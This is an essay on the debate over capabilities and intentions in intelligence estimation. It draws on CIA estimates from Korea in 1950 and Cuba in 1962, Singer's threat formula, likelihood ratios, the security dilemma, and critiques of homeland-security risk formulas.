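# Capabilities versus intentions in intelligence estimation

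## What analysts mean by capabilities and intentions

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a government needs to know but cannot look up, such as how many bombers a rival will own in three years or whether the rival will use them. Analysts use "capabilities" for what a foreign power could do and "intentions" for what it means to do. Intelligence officers, commanders and scholars have argued for about a century over how much weight each deserves, and some have held that an estimate should leave out intentions.

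The case for leaving intentions out of estimates is that analysts can count divisions and aircraft but can only guess at plans, which a leader can change overnight. A government that prepares for everything its adversary could do does not depend on that guess. The case against is largely that no government can afford to prepare for everything, so it has to choose which possible threats to take seriously, and that choice rests on a view of the adversary's intentions whether or not anyone writes it down. Most of these positions had already appeared by January 1956 in a classified journal with a small readership. The dispute has since produced a formula by the political scientist J. David Singer, which multiplies capability by intent, and a well-known confrontation in 1976, when a panel of outsiders called Team B wrote a rival estimate of the Soviet Union.

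### Estimates, their authors and their readers

The most formal kind of estimate in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the coordinated written judgment of the country's intelligence agencies on a foreign question. It dates from 1950. After the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South that June, a new director broke up its analytical office and gave the work to a Board of National Estimates. Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, chaired the board from 1952 to 1967. He wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know" in an essay collected in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994).

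The board produced the text, a committee of the agencies' representatives reviewed it, and an agency that disagreed could record its dissent. Keith Clark, in *Notes on Estimating*, put the number of estimates from the first seventeen years at more than a thousand. Eight organisations contributed to one of them, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956): the CIA, the Joint Staff, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Copies went to the people who would have to act on it, at the White House, the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, among others.

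In intelligence estimation, a capability is a course of action that an actor has the means to carry out. An intention is the action that the actor plans to take, or would take in given circumstances. In November 1950, for example, American intelligence agencies judged that China would enter the Korean War in full force if its own territory came under attack. This was a judgment about Chinese intentions, even though it described no settled plan.

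An estimate from the same war shows how analysts used both terms. By early October 1950, a United Nations force under American command had routed the North Korean army and crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. President Truman asked for estimates of the dangers in the region, the first of which was Chinese intervention. CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), dated 12 October, treats capability, intent and probability under separate headings. On capability, the agencies judged that Chinese ground forces could intervene "effectively, but not necessarily decisively." On intent, they weighed threatening statements by the Chinese premier, Chou En-lai, and troop movements into Manchuria, but found no convincing sign that China meant to intervene on a full scale. They concluded that full intervention was not probable in 1950 unless Moscow decided on a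 global war.

The Chinese offensive began in late November and within about a month had driven the UN forces from the Chinese border back below the 38th parallel. A later review by the agency's historical staff, CIA (1955), found that the agency's reports had left no doubt of China's capability to intervene, but that its analysts had frequently misread the signs of China's intentions. This division of blame seems fair, though it is slightly generous about the reporting on capabilities, since the October text had doubted that China's intervention would be decisive.

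Judging by capabilities alone would also have misled the agencies. In a companion estimate, CIA's *Threat of Soviet Intervention in Korea* (1950), they judged that Soviet forces could intervene "overwhelmingly" and almost without warning, and again found no sign that they would. The Soviet army stayed out. Ranking the two threats by capability alone would have put the Soviet Union ahead of China, which did intervene.

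### The capabilities doctrine

The CIA took from the Army the habit of stating capabilities first and treating intentions with suspicion. Under the capabilities doctrine, the intelligence officer reports what the enemy can do, and the commander plans against all of it. Harold Kehm explained where the rule came from and defended it against its critics in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* in January 1956.

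Under the older practice that Kehm describes, the intelligence officer first estimated the enemy's mission, then deduced the lines of action the enemy might take and worked out how each would affect his own side's choices. An error about the mission would spoil every later step. After the First World War, the Army decided that this method relied too much on clairvoyance and came close to urging officers to guess the worst and stake everything on the guess. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the Army's staff school used to settle the matter by citing the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day during the First World War and issued three different orders. A correct reading of von Kluck's intention in the morning would have misled his opponents by the afternoon, while what his army could do would hardly have changed.

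The new rule required the intelligence officer to determine the enemy's capabilities and present those, rather than the enemy's intentions, to the commander. The commander was then to test each plan open to him against each of those capabilities before he chose. Kehm adds a provision from the Army's field manual that he thought officers too often forgot: where evidence allowed, the intelligence officer should also give the relative probability that the enemy would use each capability. So the written doctrine never quite banned judgments about what the enemy would do, but officers' attitudes discouraged them. By the 1950s, Kehm admits, officers treated a colleague who wanted to analyse intentions much as they would treat a believer in ouija boards.

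Colonel Sanford Kirtland had attacked this attitude in a thesis at the Air War College in April 1954. Kehm answered three of his objections.

Kirtland's opening objection was that a commander can decide on capabilities alone only if he has a preponderance of force. Kehm thought this plainly wrong, because even a retreating army can compare its plans against everything the enemy might do and identify the least bad course. However, an unsigned review of Kirtland's thesis in the same issue of the journal gives a version of the objection that Kehm's reply does not answer. In that version, the United States no longer had the strength to prepare for every enemy capability and defeat it, so its commanders had to spread thin resources over many possible threats. Kehm is right that a weak commander can make the comparison, but he does not show that the commander can decide from the comparison alone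 where to put his few troops, without some view of what the enemy is likely to do.

Kehm was more sympathetic to the charge that the doctrine breeds caution. He agreed that it was largely true, but answered that leaders tend to be cautious in matters of life and death and usually should be. He blamed excessive caution on misuse of the doctrine. He had heard a successful officer boast of teaching his men to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm saw this as a return to the old method, because it assumed that the enemy would choose that capability. He thought commanders should pick the plan that would accomplish the mission most effectively in the face of all the enemy's capabilities, and that a slightly riskier plan might do so faster or with fewer deaths.

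Kehm concedes more here than he seems to notice. Suppose one plan works best if the enemy attacks and another works best if he withdraws. A commander who must weigh gains and losses across both cases needs some idea of how likely each is. He could do without it by always preparing for the worst, but Kehm has just ruled that out. So the doctrine, as Kehm interprets it, works only with the estimate of probabilities that its strictest followers refused to give.

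Kirtland's remaining objection was that the doctrine ignores potential capabilities, those the enemy will acquire between the estimate and the battle. Kehm dismissed this, replying that the doctrine had always concerned the capabilities the enemy would have at the time of the action. He added that if forecasting capabilities were illegitimate, forecasting intentions would be equally so. But he did want officers to revise their forecasts of capabilities continually. In September 1943, Allied planners judged that Germany could respond to a landing in Normandy in a certain range of ways. By June 1944, Italy was out of the war, Germany had committed forces elsewhere and the Allies had new equipment, and the range had narrowed far more than anyone could have predicted.

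After defending the doctrine on all three points, Kehm accepted Kirtland's main conclusion that estimates should consider both capabilities and intentions. The enemy's mental makeup, he wrote, is as much a fact as his training or his weapons. Commanders in the American Civil War had often known one another personally and used that knowledge to predict each other's moves. In the Pacific, Japanese soldiers were so committed to fighting to the death that their physical ability to do anything else hardly mattered. Kehm also thought that analysts could determine a government's intentions more accurately than a single commander's, because past conduct, internal politics and economic circumstances all visibly shape them. His evidence for this was thin. He noted that the British had read German intentions well in both world wars and that the Germans had read American and Russian intentions badly,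 but the German failures count against his claim as much as for it.

Kehm proposed only adding a short paragraph on enemy intentions to both the intelligence officer's estimate and the commander's. In it, the writer would either report that no reliable indications existed or state what evidence pointed to the use of one or more of the listed capabilities. Kehm wanted the paragraph kept separate to warn the commander that this was a different and weaker kind of judgment. He still feared deception, and he thought a doctrine based wholly on intentions would be worse than the existing one.

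### Gross and net capability

Kehm was thinking mainly of battlefields. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Smith asked how the doctrine applies when the reader is a president. He began by praising it, because an office can teach its staff to work out what a nation can do, while predicting what it will do takes, among other things, divination and luck. But a field commander has a single mission, in principle an unambiguous one, and can measure every enemy capability against it. A national government has many policies and interests, some unclear even to the government itself, and it faces many powers that also act on one another.

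Smith therefore separated gross capability, which is what an actor could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which is what it could achieve against the opposition it would meet. The agencies stated a gross capability when they wrote that China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, because they left out anything the United States might do to stop the troops or cut off their supplies. They stated a net capability when they wrote that China could take the island of Quemoy if Chinese Nationalist forces alone defended it. Smith pointed out that if the United States and the Soviet Union both grow stronger in the same proportion, each country's gross capabilities rise while its net capabilities stay the same.

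Policymakers need a net estimate of an adversary's capabilities, one that accounts for opposing forces, but in the most important cases analysts could not provide it. To estimate what Soviet armies could achieve in Europe, analysts would have had to judge how well American forces would resist. The military considered that judgment the commander's responsibility and kept its war plans from the intelligence agencies. As a result, Smith complained, no national estimate described the actual military balance in continental Europe. Policymakers assessed the balance themselves, sometimes without preparation.

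Kehm disliked the new terms. He argued that a gross capability has no practical meaning, because the Soviets could do almost anything if no one opposed them. In his view, every real capability is net and differs with each situation. The Soviet Union's power to start a small war in Thailand, for instance, depended on whether Burma and Thailand's allies would support the Thais. He preferred to speak of capabilities, without either label, and state the circumstances each time. Still, he accepted that a country's stock of bombs and divisions is worth estimating separately, and offered to call that its "basic" capability. He also wanted intelligence officers and planners to work out together what a country could do against opposition, by war-gaming, or playing through the moves of both sides. American military doctrine later took that approach. *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Joint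 Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2000) provides for war games that cover both adversary and friendly courses of action.

### How intent enters a list of capabilities

Smith's more important departure from Army teaching was over which capabilities an estimate can leave out. Any large state is physically capable of so many things that would affect American security that no policymaker will read the full list. Analysts can drop the trivial ones without considering intentions, but too many remain, so they also drop capabilities they think are unlikely to be used. Strict military teaching forbade this. Smith doubted that any competent officer had ever obeyed that rule, and he named three grounds on which national estimates disregard it.

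One reason analysts leave out a capability is that using it would serve none of the country's objectives, or would run against them. Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, but analysts do not raise the possibility with policymakers. They also don't dwell on the Soviet Union's undoubted ability to give up its satellites and retreat into isolation. To leave these out, an analyst must have a view of what the British and the Soviets want.

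An action may also run counter to the political, moral or psychological compulsions that bind a nation or its rulers. Smith used his own country as an example. The United States had the means to launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but he judged that no foreseeable American government could bring itself to do it. An analyst who makes this kind of judgment is making a claim about intention in the conditional sense, because he predicts that the nation would refuse to act even if the action served its aims.

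Smith's last ground for excluding an action is that its consequences would be so bad that it would be unprofitable. Judging this is partly a calculation of physical damage, but it also depends on what the leaders value and how they expect the war to go. An analyst who excludes a war on this ground is therefore estimating both. Smith found that this ground excluded very little in practice. Most ruinous actions already fail one of the other tests, and the rest, such as a general war between the Soviet Union and the United States, are too important to omit however improbable they seem.

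All three grounds are judgments of intent, and Smith knew such judgments can fail badly. He observed that few people would have predicted that the Yugoslav leader Tito could turn against Stalin, or that the Germans would support Hitler. He advised rejecting many capabilities "as improbable but none as impossible," and giving policymakers two to half a dozen alternatives, with the reasons for and against each.

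Defenders of the strict doctrine have one way to shorten the list of capabilities without judging what the enemy wants. Kehm noted that the officer need list only those that bear on his own side's mission. That may shorten the list enough on a battlefield, but it helps much less in a national estimate, where almost anything a large state does bears on some American interest.

Estimates of future forces raise the difficulty again, and neither relevance nor careful counting removes it. The CIA estimate of March 1956 covered only gross capabilities, according to its title. It said the Soviet Union could launch about 600 bombers at the United States in 1956 and about 815 in mid-1959. Many of the 1959 bombers did not exist when the agencies wrote, so the later figure rests, as the foreword explains, on judgments about what Soviet leaders would want. These included judgments that they would keep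 relying mainly on aircraft for long-range attack and would put substantial effort into building bombers. If they turned to missiles instead, the figure would be wrong. The agencies therefore wrote that the Soviet Union could and probably would acquire these forces, but declined to say with confidence that it would have them. Kehm was right that the doctrine allows forecasts of capability, but he did not mention that a forecast three years ahead is partly a forecast of the adversary's decisions.

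The reviewer of Kirtland's thesis concluded that, since intelligence officers estimate intentions at least some of the time, they should be aware when they are doing so. Otherwise an analyst may think he is working from fairly certain data about capabilities when his conclusions rest on speculation about what the enemy wants, and he will claim more certainty than he has.

### The likelihood ratio

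If analysts cannot avoid judging intent, they need a way to tell strong evidence of it from weak. The likelihood ratio provides one. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds that an analyst held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that he should hold afterwards:

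odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The October 1950 estimates contain a case that suits the method, although they include no numbers for it. China was improving roads, railways and airfields near its border with Indochina, and was sending advisers and supplies to the Viet Minh, the communist movement fighting the French there. The CIA acknowledged that all this could point to an invasion, but could equally point to an increase in aid.

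Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts by giving invasion a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that China would build roads if it planned to invade, and a 60 per cent chance that it would build them if it planned only to send aid. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so learning of the roads changes the odds to 1.5 to 4 and raises the probability of invasion to about 27 per cent. Now suppose that instead of the roads he learns of large field hospitals near the border. He gives them a probability of only 50 per cent if China plans to invade, because an invader might not have set them up yet, and 5 per cent if it plans only to send aid, because a country would hardly ever build them for that purpose. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability of invasion rises from 20 to about 71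 per cent.

The roads fitted the invasion hypothesis better than the hospitals did, but they were much weaker evidence because they fitted the rival hypothesis nearly as well. Analysts can easily ask only whether the evidence is consistent with a hostile plan, and forget to ask how likely the same evidence would be without one. An adversary who wants to deceive them tries to raise that second probability. If he can easily stage a sign of attack when he plans none, the ratio of the two probabilities falls towards 1 and the sign becomes worthless as evidence. The analyst also cannot multiply the ratios for the roads and the railways as if they were independent, because a single supply programme might explain both.

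Analysts must estimate the starting odds separately from the ratio, and in Korea those odds caused much of the error. The 1955 CIA review attributes the misreadings largely to the assumption that China could not take a decisive part in the war without setting off a world war that neither Peking nor Moscow wanted. Analysts who assume this give intervention very low odds and need strong evidence to change their minds. In Korea, they discounted one report after another of war conferences in Peking and troop movements.

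The same calculation gives a lopsided result for evidence of capability. A state that plans to invade this season must have an army within reach of the border, so the absence of one nearly rules out an invasion. The presence of an army proves much less, because states keep armies near their borders for many reasons. In the autumn of 1950, China had hundreds of thousands of troops within reach of Korea and large forces near Indochina and opposite Taiwan, but it attacked only in Korea.

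## Formulas that multiply capability by intent

A hostile plan is no immediate danger if its author has no army, and an army is no immediate danger if its owner has no wish to use it. In 1958 J. David Singer put this into a formula, in an article called "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma":

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

The pairing of capability and intent predates Singer. In *Rethinking Threat*, Vandepeer (2011) finds it in a 1947 British intelligence paper on Soviet interests, intentions and capabilities, and in an American estimate of November 1950 with almost the same title. Singer wrote it as an equation, which made it easy to remember. Most analysts have used the equation to divide up the subject, and Vandepeer does not suggest that analysts put numbers into it.

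Singer was writing about disarmament. The dilemma in his title is that governments keep weapons because they feel threatened, and feel threatened because other governments keep weapons. Under the formula, the perceived threat disappears if either the weapons or the hostile intent does. According to Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, Singer concluded that states should hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling or converting them. The proposal was not adopted, but the formula became an adage in the defence world. Greenhough adds that the Soviet threat eventually vanished because intent changed when the Soviet Union fell, not because its weapons were lost. That is broadly right, but "vanished" is too strong, because Russia kept thousands of the warheads and Western governments continued to count them.

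Both terms on the right of the equation are estimates, so the equation describes how threatened a government feels, which may differ greatly from the danger it faces. In October 1950, for example, American intelligence agencies saw little threat of a full-scale Chinese attack in Korea, but one came a few weeks later.

A government can also feel more threatened than it should. Stigler (2016) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in *The Danger of False Peril*. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even." Stigler argues that the United States could have tolerated the missiles in Cuba, since the Soviet stockpile grew from 3,322 warheads at the time to about 45,000 in 1986 without a war. That growth is good evidence that Americans could live beside a much larger arsenal, but weaker evidence that Kennedy misjudged the odds that October, because peace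 is the likelier result even when the chance of war is one in three.

### What the multiplication claims

Richard Betts, an intelligence scholar whom Vandepeer quotes, stated the main consequence of multiplying capability by intent: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." If the two factors were added instead, Britain's nuclear weapons would count as a threat to the United States however friendly Britain was.

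Multiplication also implies that doubling an adversary's capability doubles the threat, whatever its intent. That claim has a literal meaning, and can be tested, only if someone says what the two factors measure. The most natural reading is that capability is the harm an adversary would do if it attacked and intent is the probability that it will attack, so their product is the expected harm. Greenhough notes that this resembles a standard formula in risk assessment, the probability of an event times its impact. On this reading, capability has to be net, in Smith's sense, because the harm depends on the defence.

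The expected-harm reading usefully accounts for improbable disasters. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people carries the same expected loss as an attack that is certain to kill ten thousand. Betts's rule seldom applies exactly, because an analyst can rarely put the chance of attack by an armed rival at zero.

### When weapons count twice

An analyst who can count a rival's aircraft but knows little about its plans may infer the plans from the aircraft. Suppose he sets estimated intent at some constant, k, times capability. Singer's formula then becomes:

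perceived threat = capability × (k × capability) = k × capability²

If threat is capability multiplied by intent, and analysts double their estimate of intent when the arsenal doubles, the perceived threat quadruples. The analysts are counting the same aircraft twice, once as the means of attack and again as evidence of a wish to attack.

Two states that want only to defend themselves can alarm each other in this way. Suppose each has 10 units of force and k is 0.02, so each puts the other's intent at 0.2 and the threat at 2. One of them doubles its forces because it fears a third country. Its neighbour now puts the intent at 0.4 and the threat at 8, and doubles its own forces. The first state sees the threat rise from 2 to 8 and takes this as proof that it was right to arm. If both double again, each has four times its original forces and perceives sixteen times the original threat, although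 neither has planned an attack.

Singer's article was an early discussion of this spiral. The best-known treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures can look to another like preparation for attack, and the second state's response then looks hostile to the first. Few weapons are purely defensive. Stigler points out that even President Reagan's planned missile shield worried Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who feared it would let the United States strike first.

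An arms build-up can be evidence of intent, but its likelihood ratio depends on what the state is building. Tank transporters massed on a border may be strong evidence of hostility. A general rise in military spending should often hardly change the estimate of intent, because a frightened state would also spend more. Analysts are therefore mistaken when they apply the same k to every weapon and every rival.

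Mathematical modellers also had trouble combining capability and intent. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Effects of "Capability" and "Intent"*, noted that a long-standing set of models covered the growth of arsenals and a newer set covered relations between states, from friendship to hostility. The models of relations generally left out capability, even though common sense suggests that arms and intent strongly affect each other.

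### The observer's own strength

Singer's formula has no term for the strength of the state perceiving the threat. Survey experiments in China and the United States suggest that strength makes a government feel less safe, contrary to the assumption in most theories of international relations.

In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme in an attack. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success. Those who led the stronger country rated the neighbour as a greater threat than the others did. The effect was statistically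 significant but small, with a coefficient of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10.

A larger version in May 2024, with 1,434 American adults, added a group that led a much weaker country. The leaders of the strong country were more inclined than this group to think that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 on a seven-point scale, and much more willing to attack, by 1.21 on a ten-point scale. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful leads people to trust their gut instincts and existing beliefs, which tend to exaggerate threats. In support of this, the strong group more often called the situation urgent, preferred risky action now to possible losses later, and felt surer of its assessment.

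The result about intentions is the most informative, because nothing in the story gave the strong group better grounds for suspicion. The support for an attack is less surprising, since that group had a 90 per cent chance of success and the weak group only 5 per cent. Those better odds also gave the strong group a deliberate reason to prefer acting now, so agreement with that statement is a doubtful sign of gut instinct. Some respondents may also have decided to attack and then judged the neighbour harshly to justify it.

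These participants were members of the public answering questions about invented countries, but two other data sets suggest that the pattern extends beyond them. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening or hostile. The relationship held after controlling for membership of the ruling party, but official messages that Russia is both strong and surrounded could produce both beliefs.

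The other data come from 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, more than 142 million words. Words for foreign threats appeared in contexts more like those of words for American strength than those of words for American weakness. This is the weakest of the results, because the words counted as signs of strength included "capability" and its relatives, which officials used constantly when they wrote about the enemy. The analysis combined those words with "us," "we" and "our" to pick out American power, but that probably does not completely separate references to American power from references to the enemy's.

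If the effect is real, a government that arms to feel safer may judge its rivals more harshly because it has armed, even if they have done nothing. Its own judgments, as well as its rivals' reactions, would then add to the spiral. The experiments do not show how large the effect would be among officials working with real intelligence.

### Averages and scores

Analysts are often unsure of both capability and intent. Multiplying the best estimate of each gives the wrong answer when the two are correlated.

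Take an adversary that is equally likely to be one of two things. It may be a weak state with little interest in war, with capability 2 and intent 0.1, or a state that has armed itself for an attack, with capability 10 and intent 0.9. Its average capability is 6 and its average intent is 0.5, and multiplying them gives 3.0. But the threat is 0.2 in the first case and 9.0 in the second, so the true average is 4.6. The missing 1.6 is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

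average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

This error can put adversaries in the wrong order. Suppose a second adversary has a known capability of 7 and a known intent of 0.5, for a threat of 3.5. Multiplying averages makes it look more dangerous than the first adversary, when it is actually less dangerous. The error can also overstate a threat. If the first adversary were hostile in its weak version (capability 2, intent 0.9) and peaceful in its strong version (capability 10, intent 0.1), the true average would be only 1.4.

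Capability and intent are likely to be linked, because a government that has decided on war builds the forces for it, and one that already has the forces may be tempted to use them. If an office has its weapons specialists estimate capability and its political specialists estimate intent, then multiplies their answers, it leaves out this link. The remedy is to describe whole cases first, as in the example, and to average only at the end.

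Many organisations replace the quantities with scores from 1 to 5. Multiplying these scores gives a strong, peaceful state (capability 5, intent 1) the same result as a weak, hostile one (capability 1, intent 5). The sensible response to the strong state is to watch for a change of mind and avoid provoking one, while the weak state should be kept from getting weapons. A government that saw only the results would not know which policy it needed.

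A scale that starts at 1 is also inconsistent with the formula's main claim, because no score can be zero. On this scale, the strong, peaceful state scores 5 × 1 = 5 and ranks above a state that scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the same five levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the first state scores 4 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 = 1. The order reverses, although the judgments about both states are the same.

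A score also describes only one moment, and intent can change much faster than capability. A leader can abandon or adopt a plan in a day, as von Kluck did, while an air force takes years to build. The strong, peaceful state could therefore become very dangerous overnight, unlike the weak, hostile one.

An Australian defence paper of 1971, which Vandepeer quotes, does not distinguish between how fast capabilities and intentions can change. It judged that Indonesia was very unlikely to develop the "capability or intention" to mount a serious and sustained attack on the Australian mainland in that decade, and expected years of warning if either changed. That was reasonable for the ships and aircraft such an attack would need, but not for a decision in Jakarta. The conclusion holds only because an attack requires both factors, so Australia could rely on the slower one, capability, for warning,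 which a country whose neighbour already has the forces cannot do.

### Added factors

Some analysts have added opportunity to capability and intent. The result resembles the police rule that a suspect needs means, motive and opportunity, but Vandepeer points out that detectives mostly apply their rule to a crime that has already happened. They look for the person who fits the crime, while an intelligence analyst also has to imagine the event.

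Another addition is vulnerability, the weakness of the target. Like opportunity, it helps turn gross capability into net capability. It became prominent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments turned their attention to enemies who needed only very small forces. In July 2005, four men with home-made bombs carried out the largest attack on London since the Second World War. A measure of capability that identifies the few states able to invade a country is much less useful for identifying four such men among millions. For Vandepeer, the drawback of vulnerability is that a modern society offers an almost endless list of targets.

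The US Department of Homeland Security used a formula of this kind to help decide what to protect:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The threat term already includes a judgment of the attacker's intent, and usually of his capability. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, found that this literature centres on the same three factors.

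Multiplying the factors is sound for a single, fully described attack. Problems arise when officials estimate the factors separately and use the results to rank targets. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its factors, as in the example of the two-sided adversary. He adds that the risks for separate targets cannot simply be summed, that the scores do not show where money would do the most good, and that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

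His deeper objection is that attackers respond to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong because the attacker reacted to it, which an earthquake could not do.

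Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting either toll to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose on these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. He then has a 60 per cent chance of launching B and succeeding, and a 40 per cent chance of dropping B and trying A. Protecting heavily against B alone now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The best defence changes because of what the attacker can learn, even though the defender knows the same things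 in both versions.

Cox prefers that the defender work out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then choose the defence for which that reply does the least harm. This accounts for the attacker's adaptation better than multiplying fixed numbers. However, the defender must still estimate intent, because the calculation depends on assumptions about the attacker's goals. In the example, the attacker cares only about the chance of success. An attacker who wanted to hit a particular city would behave differently, and the calculation would have to change.

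In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed the department's risk analysis. The committee accepted the three factors as a reasonable framework but found that none of the department's methods outside natural disasters were yet good enough to support decisions.

Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, had used a similar product in the 1970s to measure the power of nations:

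perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + national will)

Critical mass stands for population and territory. Cline's second bracket is about resolve, which need not involve hostility, but it is a multiplier like Singer's intent. An analyst who raises it from 0.5 to 1 doubles a country's estimated power without counting one more soldier or factory, so the least measurable part of the formula can change the result more than years of careful work on the rest.

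### The formula as a checklist

The best defence of these formulas is that they remind people what to ask. Glen Segell, whom Vandepeer cites, says the capability-and-intent approach has lasted partly because it is simple to teach, which matters in agencies where staff turn over quickly. A new analyst taught this approach will at least notice when a report on a rival's missiles contains nothing about why the rival would fire them. The British government used the pair this way, without numbers, in 2009, when it wrote that no state would have both the intent and the capability to threaten the independence of the UK mainland in the foreseeable future.

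Multiplying probabilities also helps correct worst-case thinking. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises American officials for adding probabilities instead of multiplying them. Stigler cites an argument by the political scientist John Mueller that a terrorist group would have to complete 20 steps to build a nuclear weapon, and that failure at any one would end the project. If the group had a 90 per cent chance at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing all 20 would be about 12 per cent. Someone who assessed each step separately could miss how low the combined chance is. The steps may not be independent, however, because a group skilled enough to complete the first ten is probably better than average at the rest.

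Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox quote, defended the homeland-security formula in modest terms, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk." That may be fair for deciding which dangers deserve a closer look, but it does not justify dividing a budget in proportion to the scores, because the attacker can respond to how the defender spends it.

Stigler's own method asks about capability and intent without multiplying them. He calls the chance that a state will refrain from attacking "half the threat equation," then lists dozens of questions about it and about the state's ability to act, such as whether a threatening speech was meant for an audience at home, whether the state fears retaliation, and whether it could attack without a long and visible mobilisation. He admits that he chose the questions to counter a habit of exaggerating threats, and they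 do favour lower estimates. An analyst in October 1950 could have used several of them to explain away Chou En-lai's warnings about Korea. Stigler does say that no answer should automatically lower the estimate of a threat. A checklist also has one advantage over multiplication, because it records the analyst's reason for discounting a speech, so a colleague can challenge it.

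## Whether an adversary's intentions can be known

Analysts using Singer's formula or Stigler's checklist must estimate intent, but some parts of an intention are much easier to discover than others. A spy could copy a signed order to attack, which analysts call a secret because it exists and could in principle be discovered. But even a leader may not know what he will do in a crisis that has not yet come. Analysts call that choice a mystery, meaning a question with no settled answer yet because it depends on decisions not yet made.

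### Secrets and mysteries

Sherman Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) drew this distinction early, though without the labels, by dividing the uncertain statements in an estimate into those about things someone could know and those about things nobody knows. The number of Soviet Bison bombers was knowable because some official in Moscow had the exact figure, even though the CIA and the US Air Force still disagreed about it. But nobody knew how many Blinder bombers the Soviet Union would have in five years, because its leaders might not have decided yet or might change their minds. As an illustration, Kent suggested asking a friend about his plans for next year's holiday, writing down the answer and asking again a year later.

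The labels became familiar in the 1990s through Joseph Nye and Gregory Treverton, who had both held senior posts at the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's board, though it isn't clear that either man coined them. Treverton (2011), in *Sensemaking*, credits the division to "I and others" and calls a question a "puzzle" if it has a definite answer in principle, such as how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had. A mystery has no such answer. Treverton explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that an analyst can only frame it, by identifying the factors that will decide the outcome and asking how they have interacted before.

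In *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, Nye used the distinction between secrets and mysteries to argue for a change in how agencies work. He thought secrets had mattered more during the Cold War, but that afterwards more of policymakers' questions were mysteries, including some about Russia that even President Yeltsin could not have answered. An agency that concentrates on stealing secrets may neglect the varied open sources that help with mysteries. The advice is sound, but the history is slightly oversimplified. Whether Moscow would fight over Berlin was a mystery, and it was as important as any Cold War question.

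The word "intention" covers both secrets and mysteries. What a state plans to do now is a secret. What it would do in other circumstances may be partly a secret, if its staff have written a plan for them, but whether it would carry out that plan is a mystery until the leader decides. An analyst with a copy of a war plan would know where the planned attack would fall, and would probably think an attack more likely. He would still have to estimate whether the leader would give the order, since general staffs write plans for many wars that their countries never fight.

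### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba, whose communist leader, Fidel Castro, had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. In an August estimate, the CIA had called Cuba's military capabilities essentially defensive. As the shipments grew, American agencies issued a new estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), on 19 September.

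The agencies accepted that the Soviet Union could put medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba and would gain considerable military advantage by doing so, but they judged that it probably would not. They thought the Soviet motive was mainly political, in that Moscow wanted to keep a friendly government in power and feared that the United States would overthrow it. The weapons then arriving, largely for air and coastal defence, fitted that aim. An offensive base, however, might provoke the invasion that the Soviets wanted to prevent, and the agencies wrote that the Soviets "evidently" recognised this. Putting missiles in Cuba would also break with past Soviet practice and show a far greater willingness to take risks.

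The agencies were less confident about smaller steps. They thought Moscow might be tempted to send light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles if it believed the United States would not react. They also thought a submarine base was more likely than the longer-range missiles.

On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

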